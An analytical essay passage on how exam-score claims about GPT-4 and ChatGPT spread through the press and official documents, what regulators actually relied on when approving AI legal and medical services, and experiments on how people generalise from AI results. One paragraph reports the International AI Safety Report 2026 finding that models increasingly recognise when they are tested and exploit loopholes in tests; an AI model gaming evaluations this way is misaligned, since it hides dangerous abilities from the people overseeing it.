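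The journal version appeared on 9 February 2023 with a press release from its publisher, PLOS. Scimex's *ChatGPT can (almost) pass the US Medical Licensing Exam* (2023) reproduces the release for journalists. PLOS gave several answers about whether ChatGPT had passed, and a reporter could have quoted any of them accurately. In the headline, ChatGPT could "(almost)" pass; in the line below, it had passing scores; in the first sentence, it scored at or around the threshold; and in a quotation, the researchers celebrated "reaching the passing score".

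PLOS kept the most important condition, stating that ChatGPT scored between 52.4% and 75.0% after the researchers had removed indeterminate responses. Scimex's own summary, at the top of the same page, gives the range without that condition. Busy reporters are most likely to read the summary, which doesn't indicate that ChatGPT's multiple-choice score on Step 1 falls to 36.1% when every question counts.

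Some reporters also received comments from outside experts. In Science Media Centre's *AI that can (almost) pass a medical licensing exam*, Collin Bjork, who teaches science communication at Massey University in New Zealand, called the claim "overblown". Bjork pointed out that all but one of the researchers worked for Ansible Health, a young company backed by venture capital that would probably need to raise more money soon. As with Casetext, the financial motive is mainly a reason to check the parts that depend on the researchers' own judgment, and it does not make the score wrong.

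Kung and colleagues reported that 88.9% of ChatGPT's responses contained at least one significant insight, and suggested that ChatGPT could help teach medicine. Bjork objected that their definition of an insight was too vague to be useful. A student who does not yet know the subject also cannot tell true insights from false ones, and ChatGPT was right only a little more than half the time.

Simon McCallum, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, pointed out that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT three times since its release, so the study already described an old version and could understate what the current one could do. But he then went well beyond the study's claims by saying that Google's Med-PaLM could advise patients as well as a professional GP. The evidence was that clinicians had judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long written answers to be in line with scientific consensus,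 compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. Writing a sound answer to a question is only part of a GP's job, which also includes examining patients and working out what to ask them.

Scimex published a third comment, from Alex Polyakov, a medical educator at the University of Melbourne. Polyakov repeated the range of 52.4% to 75.0% without the condition and concluded from it that ChatGPT could reach the passing score, but warned that it should not replace human teaching and assessment. The comment ends with a disclosure that ChatGPT helped write it.

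### Whether this coverage was typical

Newspapers ran bold headlines about medical AI long before ChatGPT. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) examined coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Guardian* from 1980 to October 2019. One example is a *Wall Street Journal* headline from the early 1990s saying that a computer "brain" had outperformed doctors at diagnosing heart attacks. The underlying study tested a neural network on 331 emergency patients with chest pain. It found the network more sensitive than the physicians, but concluded only that such a system "may be a valuable aid".

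Their search produced 365 articles. They selected eleven of the 169 from before 2015 to discuss. For the later period, they removed duplicates and asked three yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 171 articles: whether it presented AI as replacing the doctor, whether it presented AI as outperforming the doctor, and whether it presented AI as a person.

The answer to at least one of the three questions was yes in 38% of these articles, and the answer to all three was yes in 16%. *The Wall Street Journal* used at least one of these framings in 49% of its articles, compared with 31% for the *Telegraph* and 29% for *The Guardian*. Bunz and Braghieri worry that a system described as better than a doctor seems above criticism.

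The study recorded how articles described AI but did not check whether the descriptions were true, so the 38% is not an error rate. It would include an article that accurately reported a system beating doctors on a narrow task. The study also cautions that three newspapers cannot represent the English-language press. Its data end three years before ChatGPT, so it shows that journalists already had a habit of comparing AI with doctors when the exam results arrived, but not how they covered those results.

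Later studies found different tones in news coverage of AI. The Constructive Institute (2025), a Danish journalism centre, analysed 26 articles about AI in healthcare that Danish media published over 15 months, and found the framing overly positive. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, found a generally cautious tone and an emphasis on everyday uses. The dailies' coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

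The bar exam story only partly fits that last finding. The legal news sites that relied on Casetext's announcement did give the most enthusiastic reports, while Reuters included a sceptical response from NCBE. But Reuters still printed the 90th percentile figure, because an outside source can make a story more balanced without checking its figures.

### What courts and governments wrote

John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, was probably the most senior official to repeat the bar exam claim. He devoted much of his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts to AI, and wrote that law professors report, with "awe and angst", that AI can apparently earn Bs on law school assignments and "even pass the bar exam". He did not name the professors or the model, or give the score.

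Roberts's sentence is more careful than most of the news coverage because he attributed the claim to others, added "apparently" and gave no percentile. He also described lawyers filing briefs that cited cases an AI system had made up, and wrote that any use of AI requires caution and humility. The claim he repeated, that AI can pass, is also the part that held up in Martínez's re-analysis. A reader could still take the sentence as evidence that AI is close to doing a lawyer's work, because Roberts did not explain what the exam leaves out.

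The UK government published its most detailed account of AI capabilities, the discussion paper *Frontier AI*, in October 2023, ahead of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper lists high scores on school and undergraduate exams among the abilities of leading models and cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Its main text does not name the bar exam. A timeline of notable achievements includes a passing score on the USMLE, dated 20 March 2023. For this score, the paper cites a study of GPT-4 by Nori and colleagues instead of the paper by Kung and colleagues on the original ChatGPT. That was the better choice because GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on medical questions.

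The government introduced the list by noting that models do these things "with varying degrees of success and reliability". In a later passage on limitations, it reported a debate over whether high performance reflects general reasoning or memorised material and simple rules of thumb. It cited evidence that models do worse on questions reworded to differ from the text in their training data. This doubt applies directly to exam scores, but the paper does not connect the two.

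In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK Government Office for Science says that developers describe their models as strong general reasoners and cite exam results, including the Uniform Bar Exam, as evidence. The next paragraph calls these apparent abilities limited and notes that the models often fail at fairly simple problems. Elsewhere the document warns that how a developer runs a test may affect the result, that training data may have included the test questions, and that developers carry out the most extensive evaluations themselves, with little peer review. It also points out that AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their models.

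These are much the same weaknesses that Martínez and the medical examiners looked into. The office identified them without re-running anything, but put them in an annex. A minister who read only the main paper would have learned that models score highly on exams, and would have had to work out alone how the later caveats applied.

US senators did not mention exam results when they opened two early hearings on AI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a May 2023 hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, none of the senators' opening statements mentions an exam. Richard Blumenthal began by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Richard Durbin mentioned software that turns a sketch of a website on a napkin into working code, which resembles a demonstration that OpenAI gave when it launched GPT-4.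 These senators seem to have found demonstrations more persuasive than test scores, or at least easier to explain.

The opening statements at a health hearing that November had even less to do with the exam claims. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024), Edward Markey spoke about bias, privacy and automated insurance denials, and Roger Marshall about paperwork and biological weapons. The first witness, a lawyer for older people in Wisconsin, described an 81-year-old man whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation around the date an algorithm had predicted. His doctors disagreed, and he eventually won on appeal. The algorithm forecast how long a patient would stay, and a chatbot's exam score has no bearing on that task.

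Nobody appears to have published a count of how often policy documents cite the exam papers, so it is hard to say whether Roberts and the UK government are typical. Even a complete count would show only that officials had repeated a claim, not that they believed it or that it changed any decision. Roberts, for example, might have written the same warning about AI in the courts even if no model had ever taken the bar exam.

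### How far the corrections travelled

The bar exam correction reached several of the same audiences as the original claim. Reuters covered Martínez's criticism in 2023. Oranje's article also cites it, but only in an endnote, which says that recent research "has questioned" the figure. The main text states the 90th percentile figure without qualification and does not explain what was wrong with it, even though NCBE's staff were unusually well placed to describe how February and July candidates differ.

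A second round of coverage followed when a journal published the re-analysis on 30 March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. Tech Brew (2024) reported within a week that the paper questioned both the score and its interpretation. The New York State Bar Association invited Martínez to speak at a course for practising lawyers and posted his paper on its website. When Live Science asked OpenAI for a response, a spokesperson referred the reporter to an appendix to the GPT-4 report, which states that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam. The response did not address the main objection, which was the choice of comparison group.

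Live Science's report on the correction, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, introduced new errors. It puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among first-time test-takers, but that is its rank among people who passed. Martínez's estimate for first-timers is the 62nd. The article makes the same mistake for the written half, giving first-timers the 15th percentile instead of the 42nd. It also claims that GPT-4 reached the top 10% only in comparison with repeat test-takers, but the comparison was with February candidates, who include many first-timers.

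All three mistakes, like the original one, are about who is in the reference group. They all make GPT-4 look worse, or the original claim less defensible, than the evidence supports. Someone who believed OpenAI in 2023 and Live Science in 2024 would have gone from overestimating GPT-4 to underestimating it. The drop from the 90th percentile to the 48th is one and a half times the correct drop for first-time candidates, from the 90th to the 62nd.

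The original figure is still easy to find. Illinois Tech's press release and Casetext's article both give the 90th percentile without a correction. NCBE's website still hosts Oranje's article, with the correction in the endnote. These pages are old, but a search engine or chatbot can present them to someone who doesn't know the figure was later corrected.

The official documents needed less correction because they mostly omitted GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. Roberts and the UK government referred to passes and high scores, but gave the percentile in none of their texts. The false part of the claim therefore spread mostly through company announcements, the university and the press, while officials repeated the part that was roughly true. Their harder problem was working out what a true pass implies about a system's usefulness, which correcting the percentile does not settle.

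### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent recent official assessment, addresses that problem directly. It gives governments a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments commissioned the series after the Bletchley Park summit, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also on the panel that reviewed the UK's 2023 discussion paper.

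Bengio and colleagues still begin their introduction with exams. They write that leading systems "now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine", and that such systems could not reliably do so when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. Both statements fit the evidence, but the introduction does not name any exam, model or study, and it gives no scores or comparison with human candidates.

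The executive summary, a few pages earlier, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before a model's release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In the first chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. They add that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in many subjects, including undergraduate law exams, but still fail at some basic tasks.

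The emphasis was different in 2023, when a section of the UK government's discussion paper argued that AI could be more capable than evaluations indicate. Users kept discovering abilities that developers had missed, and better prompts, tools and supporting software could improve performance without retraining the model. A regulator who followed that argument would treat a test score as a minimum. The 2026 report's account of the evaluation gap would instead lead a regulator to expect a system to be less useful at work than its score suggests.

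The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a score. A test may overstate how reliably a system does a whole job and still miss something dangerous that it can do with the right tools. Bengio and colleagues worry about the second error as well. They report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot give legal advice should therefore worry mainly that its exam score overstates its ability, while someone assessing what a criminal could do with the same model has more reason to worry that tests have missed something.

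## What regulators and legislatures relied on when they made decisions

Chief Justice Roberts and the UK government repeated exam results in documents that made no decisions. Other public bodies have had to rule on specific AI products for legal and medical work, and some have published their reasons. An English regulator approved an AI-based law firm and Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, but neither cited an exam score. Both relied mainly on limits to what the systems could do and on checks by qualified people, and published little evidence of how well the systems worked.

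### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that mislead consumers. According to its *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the online service DoNotPay advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the service started in 2015 by helping people fight traffic tickets and later claimed it could replace the legal industry with AI.

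In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to judge the quality of its legal features. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about its chatbot.

One member of the public wanted the order to require warnings about inaccurate legal advice. The FTC declined, pointing to the order's broad ban on misleading claims. DoNotPay must now have "competent and reliable evidence" before it makes any claim about legal services.

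A bar exam score would be poor evidence for DoNotPay's claims, because it measures how well a model answered set questions, but the company's promises were about the documents its customers would receive. However, the FTC's rule covers only what a company says and sets no minimum quality for AI legal services, so a company that promises less needs less evidence.

### An AI law firm in England

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had to decide in advance whether Garfield.Law, an AI service that helps businesses recover unpaid debts, could operate. It authorised the service in May 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reported that the Law Society of England and Wales called the decision a significant milestone but said safeguards were essential.

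The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* lists what the regulator checked. The firm had to show how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, a restriction meant to limit the damage from invented cases. It needs the client's approval for each step, and the firm watches claims more closely during the launch period. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

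The announcement gives no exam score, error rate or other test result. The SRA judged the firm's procedures and made sure that someone would answer for mistakes. The only professional exams involved are the ones the solicitors passed.

Whether an AI legal service is worth allowing also depends on what many of its customers would otherwise have. Garfield initially handled claims for debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* gives its prices as £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before court action and £50 for a claim form with supporting particulars. A creditor owed a few hundred pounds may otherwise have no lawyer, so the service could be worth allowing even if a good solicitor would do better. A percentile among bar candidates would not help a regulator compare the service with having no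 lawyer.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah came closer to giving an AI system part of a doctor's job. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system can renew existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it would not intervene.

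The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites no exam score. Its main evidence of Doctronic's ability is a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations, in which Doctronic's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Experts judged Doctronic better in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed, but the proposal omits how often they judged the clinician better. Matt Pavelle, who signed the agreement as Doctronic's chief executive, co-wrote the study.

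This evidence is closer to medical practice than an exam is, but it comes from urgent care, where clinicians diagnose new complaints. Renewing a prescription requires judging whether a drug chosen months ago is still safe, which it may not be if the patient's kidneys have got worse. Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% figure among the key points of its launch coverage, where readers could easily mistake it for a success rate for renewals.

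The agreement partly makes up for this with three phases of supervision. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If reviewers found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 250 patients. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or one in 417. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every serious error. The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure certain results, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but unlike a licensing exam, which has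 a pass mark, it sets no minimum for any of them.

Utah also treats the responsible professionals differently than England does. The state agreed not to enforce certain professional-conduct rules against clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI prescription renewal. Patients can still sue the company.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was already operating safely because several medical professionals had vetted it before launch and a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it offers little evidence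 about the later ones, when prescriptions will go out before a physician has seen them. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to work independently.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy came close to conceding this in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. It wrote that the safety and effectiveness of such renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. The office treated this as a reason to continue the pilot, since it would produce the missing data.

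Its other argument was that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. Covering doctors often approve them with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The memo also includes the best reply, that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and that a full medical record matters most in chronic illness.

The office had to decide whether to require Doctronic to have that record before renewing a drug. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to share their records or book a free consultation. One reason was that the approved list of about 190 drugs already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, the office called for laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing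 flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had stayed on the list after the experts' review before launch. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about such drugs after going through the list. They could not have identified those concerns from a high agreement rate in urgent care.

About three months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription refills with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physician reviewers generally agreed with the AI over the first five months, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state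 then began an independent review. By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Bills on AI prescribing

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill doesn't require the system to pass an exam, and it largely leaves the state and the FDA to decide what evidence is enough.

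The sponsor, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, had proposed the same idea in the previous Congress, according to BillSponsor's *House Bill 206*. That Congress opened in January 2023, and because the House numbers its bills in order of introduction, number 206 dates from its first weeks. GPT-4's bar exam result came out that March, too late to have prompted the proposal, but the preprint on ChatGPT and the medical exam was already public.

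Schweikert's office has also reposted press coverage of the 2025 bill, some of it sceptical. Stewart (2025) reports in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* that physicians who study AI want more research before any AI tool writes prescriptions, if one ever should. By April 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had not left committee, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*.

Proposals for state law include both restricting clinical AI and licensing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2993* would penalise doctors who let AI prescribe without keeping full control and responsibility. The *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, offers states a model law for licensing clinical AI. Whether a system needs a licence would depend on how independently it acts and how serious the patient's condition is. The institute argues that the real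 alternative to regulated AI is unregulated use outside the health system. This argument does not depend on whether the AI can pass an exam.

### Congress's researchers test AI on their own work

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research arm of Congress, had a more specific interest in whether AI could reduce its backlog of bill summaries. FedScoop reported that the service's interim director was "very excited" in 2024 about developing five models for the task. The Committee on House Administration (2024) urged the Library of Congress to make this work a priority.

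Karen Donfried, the current director, gave the committee the results on 25 June 2026. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), the service had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts the number of summaries at 3,000. If both figures are right, the models produced about three summaries per bill on average, and fewer than 90 summaries met the standards. Donfried told lawmakers that AI was not ready to replace staff.

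This evidence is far more directly relevant to the decision than an exam score, and it changed what the service did. Donfried explains in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* that staff then split the work into steps and looked for ones where AI could help, such as identifying the bills about to reach a vote.

But the 3% figure could mislead people about AI in general. It pools results from six models over two years of rapid progress, so lawmakers can't tell from it how the newest model did. It also counts a summary that needs one correction the same as a useless one, and it comes without a pass rate for human analysts' first drafts. CRS plans to spend a year comparing five commercial tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, which should give more current results.

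In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, chairman Bryan Steil praised a tool that one member's staff had built to summarise bills and recommend floor strategy, and noted that each analysis cost less than a dollar. The low price is a good reason to try such a tool, but lawmakers would need a test like the service's own to know whether its summaries are accurate.

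### What the UK's testers measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities but does not license products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. The tests start with something like an exam and then move closer to real work.

For the first step, the institute wrote its own chemistry and biology questions, more than 280 in each subject, and kept them private to reduce the risk of contamination. It also gave them to experts, mostly people with PhDs, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, which implies a score of around 61%, so they still lost nearly 40% of the marks.

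The institute then asked models to write instructions for laboratory experiments. AI graders scored the instructions out of 10, with a score below 5 meaning that an essential component was missing, and researchers tried selected instructions in a real laboratory. In a separate study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those with access to AI as for those with only the internet. Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

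These later steps can reveal failures that a question set would miss. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the design because of errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. The institute cautions that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact, and that they may underestimate what a model can do at its best.

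### Whether exam headlines still had an effect

The approvals fit the view that evidence other than exam headlines settled officials' decisions well. The idea that the headlines first got officials interested in AI is harder to support, because the official reasons were different. Doctronic's proposal to Utah begins with the shortage of primary care doctors, which affects all or part of every county in the state except five. In England, the senior judge Colin Birss praised Garfield for improving access to justice.

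More worryingly, the headlines may have made officials accept weaker evidence. An official who has heard for years that AI passes medical exams might not ask why a study of urgent care should settle a question about renewals. Utah's agreement is consistent with this, but the purpose of the state's AI office is a simpler explanation. Utah created the office in 2024 to waive rules temporarily and collect evidence during the trial, so it would probably have accepted incomplete evidence even if no chatbot had ever taken an exam. The FTC, by contrast, demanded more evidence from DoNotPay than the company had.

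The approvals show that a developer can get permission for an AI product to do regulated work without relying on an exam score. Exam results may still have influenced the decisions, since officials rarely write down everything that made an idea seem reasonable. A better test of that influence would compare what the same agency required of similar products before and after 2023.

Refusals would show what evidence an agency considered too weak, but they are harder to find than approvals. Utah classifies companies' applications to its programme as protected records, so outsiders mostly learn about the successful ones.

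## Experiments and surveys on what people infer from AI results

Experiments can show more directly than official documents how AI results influence people, because researchers control what participants see and ask for their estimates of AI capability right afterwards. The most important question is how people generalize from a result on one task to other tasks. A reader who uses a bar exam score to judge whether a system could draft a contract has to assume something about how the two tasks are related.

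### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest that people base their assumptions about AI on their experience of other people, a habit the paper calls human projection. People assume that a system has a single level of ability within a field, such as mathematics, which affects its chances of success on every task in that field. They also assume that tasks that are hard for people are hard for the system.

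Both assumptions work fairly well for human test-takers, and most modern exams use statistical models based on similar assumptions. A pupil who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add fractions, and one who can't add fractions will probably fail at the equation. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. AI systems can break this pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux cite ChatGPT, which passed a business school course but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

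People may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ is 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty and 1 for someone who relies on it completely.

### A worked example

Suppose the manager of a law firm projects completely (λ = 1), and so expects a strong AI system to perform like a strong trainee and a weak one like a weak trainee. The manager thinks a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak. The numbers in this example are invented.

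| Task | Chance of success if strong | Chance of success if weak |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: answer a difficult exam question | 60% | 10% |
| Easy: copy the dates in a contract into a letter | 95% | 70% |

Before seeing any results, the manager gives the system a 35% chance on an exam question and an 82.5% chance on a letter, which are the averages of the two columns. The system then answers an exam question correctly. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the result, so the chance that the system is strong becomes

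(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

The manager's estimate for the letter rises to about 91%. Success on a letter would have been much weaker evidence, raising the estimate for the exam question only from 35% to 39%. But failure on a letter would have cut it to 17%, because a strong trainee would almost never fail at one.

Suppose the system actually answers 80% of exam questions correctly but gets only 60% of letters right. After seeing one correct exam answer, the manager overestimates its chance of getting a letter right by 31 percentage points. If the manager instead sees it get a letter wrong, they underestimate its chance of answering an exam question correctly by 63 points.

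The manager's arithmetic is correct, but the table describes trainees, not this system. More exam results would make the overestimate worse. If the system answered eight out of ten exam questions correctly, the manager would be almost certain it was strong and give it a 95% chance on a letter. A long exam can therefore make someone very confident about a task it never tested.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths problems

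To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for AI did not follow their difficulty for people. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. It failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including the problems that nearly everyone could solve.

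In the main experiment, 911 online participants each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants in both groups could earn small bonuses for accurate estimates.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a maths problem, which was almost right. But their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's success rate stayed close to 80%, so they overestimated it on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest. Asking people only how good ChatGPT was at maths would have missed both errors.

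Human difficulty affected estimates for ChatGPT about half as much as estimates for a random person. This may mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they thought of it as a very good mathematician. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second explanation. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for a random person fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT.

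They also had participants estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, see whether it had solved a different problem, and then revise their estimate. As projection predicts, success on a hard problem raised estimates more than success on an easy one. The published coefficients imply a difference of about 13 points. Failure on an easy problem lowered estimates about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

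Readers of an exam headline have to make a slightly different inference, from success on hard questions to success on easier everyday tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this inference. They always asked for revised estimates on hard problems, because estimates for easy ones were already close to 100% and had little room to rise. This suggests that many people overestimate AI on easy tasks before they read any headline. The experiment also covered only school maths, whereas readers of exam news have to judge from an exam result how well AI would do a job.

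Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI system needs a starting point, and human performance is a familiar one. Projection misleads more when the tasks that are hard for AI differ more from those that are hard for humans. The medical examiners' weak correlations for ChatGPT suggest that difficulty for AI and difficulty for humans can also differ on professional exams.

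### Deciding which tasks to hand over

Projection can also distort decisions about where to use AI. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that has easy and hard tasks and projects completely. If the AI beats the firm's staff on the hard tasks, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than the staff, the firm stops using it altogether. The firm never settles on dividing the tasks between AI and staff, even when that would be best.

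In this model, a firm that starts pessimistic can stay pessimistic forever, because it never uses the AI and so never sees it succeed. When Dreyfuss and Raux let the technology improve over time, the same habit of thought leads the firm to underestimate AI and adopt it too late, then to overestimate it and use it for too much.

An experiment tested part of this theory on 117 online participants, who assigned maths problems to either a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the primary-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best choice was therefore to give the AI only the high-school problems. Participants made 60 practice choices, saw whether each one succeeded, and then made a final decision about 20 more problems.

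Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI that had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The other half worked with an AI that the researchers described as a black box.

| Final decision | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for high-school problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Of those who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it everything, even after 60 rounds of feedback. But more than half made the best choice, so projection did not stop most people from learning. Dreyfuss and Raux had also chosen the success rates to make overuse likely, so the 34% is a poor guide to how often it happens elsewhere.

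The comparison does not show that Morgan's human-like features were the cause. Calling something a black box tells people they don't know how it works, and that alone could make them more careful. The rise in best choices is also less certain than the fall in overuse, because an earlier sample of 309 people showed only the fall, perhaps because many of them misjudged which problems people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux then labelled the problems by school level and ran the experiment again.

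### Mistakes that look unreasonable

In their third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied underestimates outside the laboratory, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so it gives sound advice but sometimes answers the wrong question.

Some useless answers seem to come from more reasonable misunderstandings than others. When a parent asked which car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to put it, while another discussed brands of baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux had parents rate real conversations and picked five pairs of answers that were about equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed.

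They then showed five conversations each to 905 people who were parents or hoped to become parents. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable ones for 451 people and the less reasonable ones for the other 454. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey was right and rated their trust in it.

The less reasonable mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered trust 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect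 on choosing the link.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and its matching method does not measure similarity the way people do. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem confused or inattentive, but Dewey had only retrieved the wrong entry from its library. The same kind of inference could lead people who have seen an AI system fail at spelling to dismiss it, even if it does well on professional work.

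### From one subject to another

These experiments cover one field at a time, but exam news often prompts claims about AI in general. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how far people generalise across 79 tasks. They took questions from two collections used to test language models, on subjects ranging from mathematics and literature to law and business.

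Vafa and colleagues asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They eventually collected 18,972 responses.

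People generalised selectively. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect their view of whether a model could do basic arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to affect their view of whether it could answer a question about metabolism. Dreyfuss and Raux see this as compatible with their theory, since people may think of ability in maths as closely linked to ability in physics but mostly separate from ability in literature. If people treat exam results the same way, a bar exam pass should raise their estimates of a model's ability in other legal work and have little effect on their estimates of its ability in medicine.

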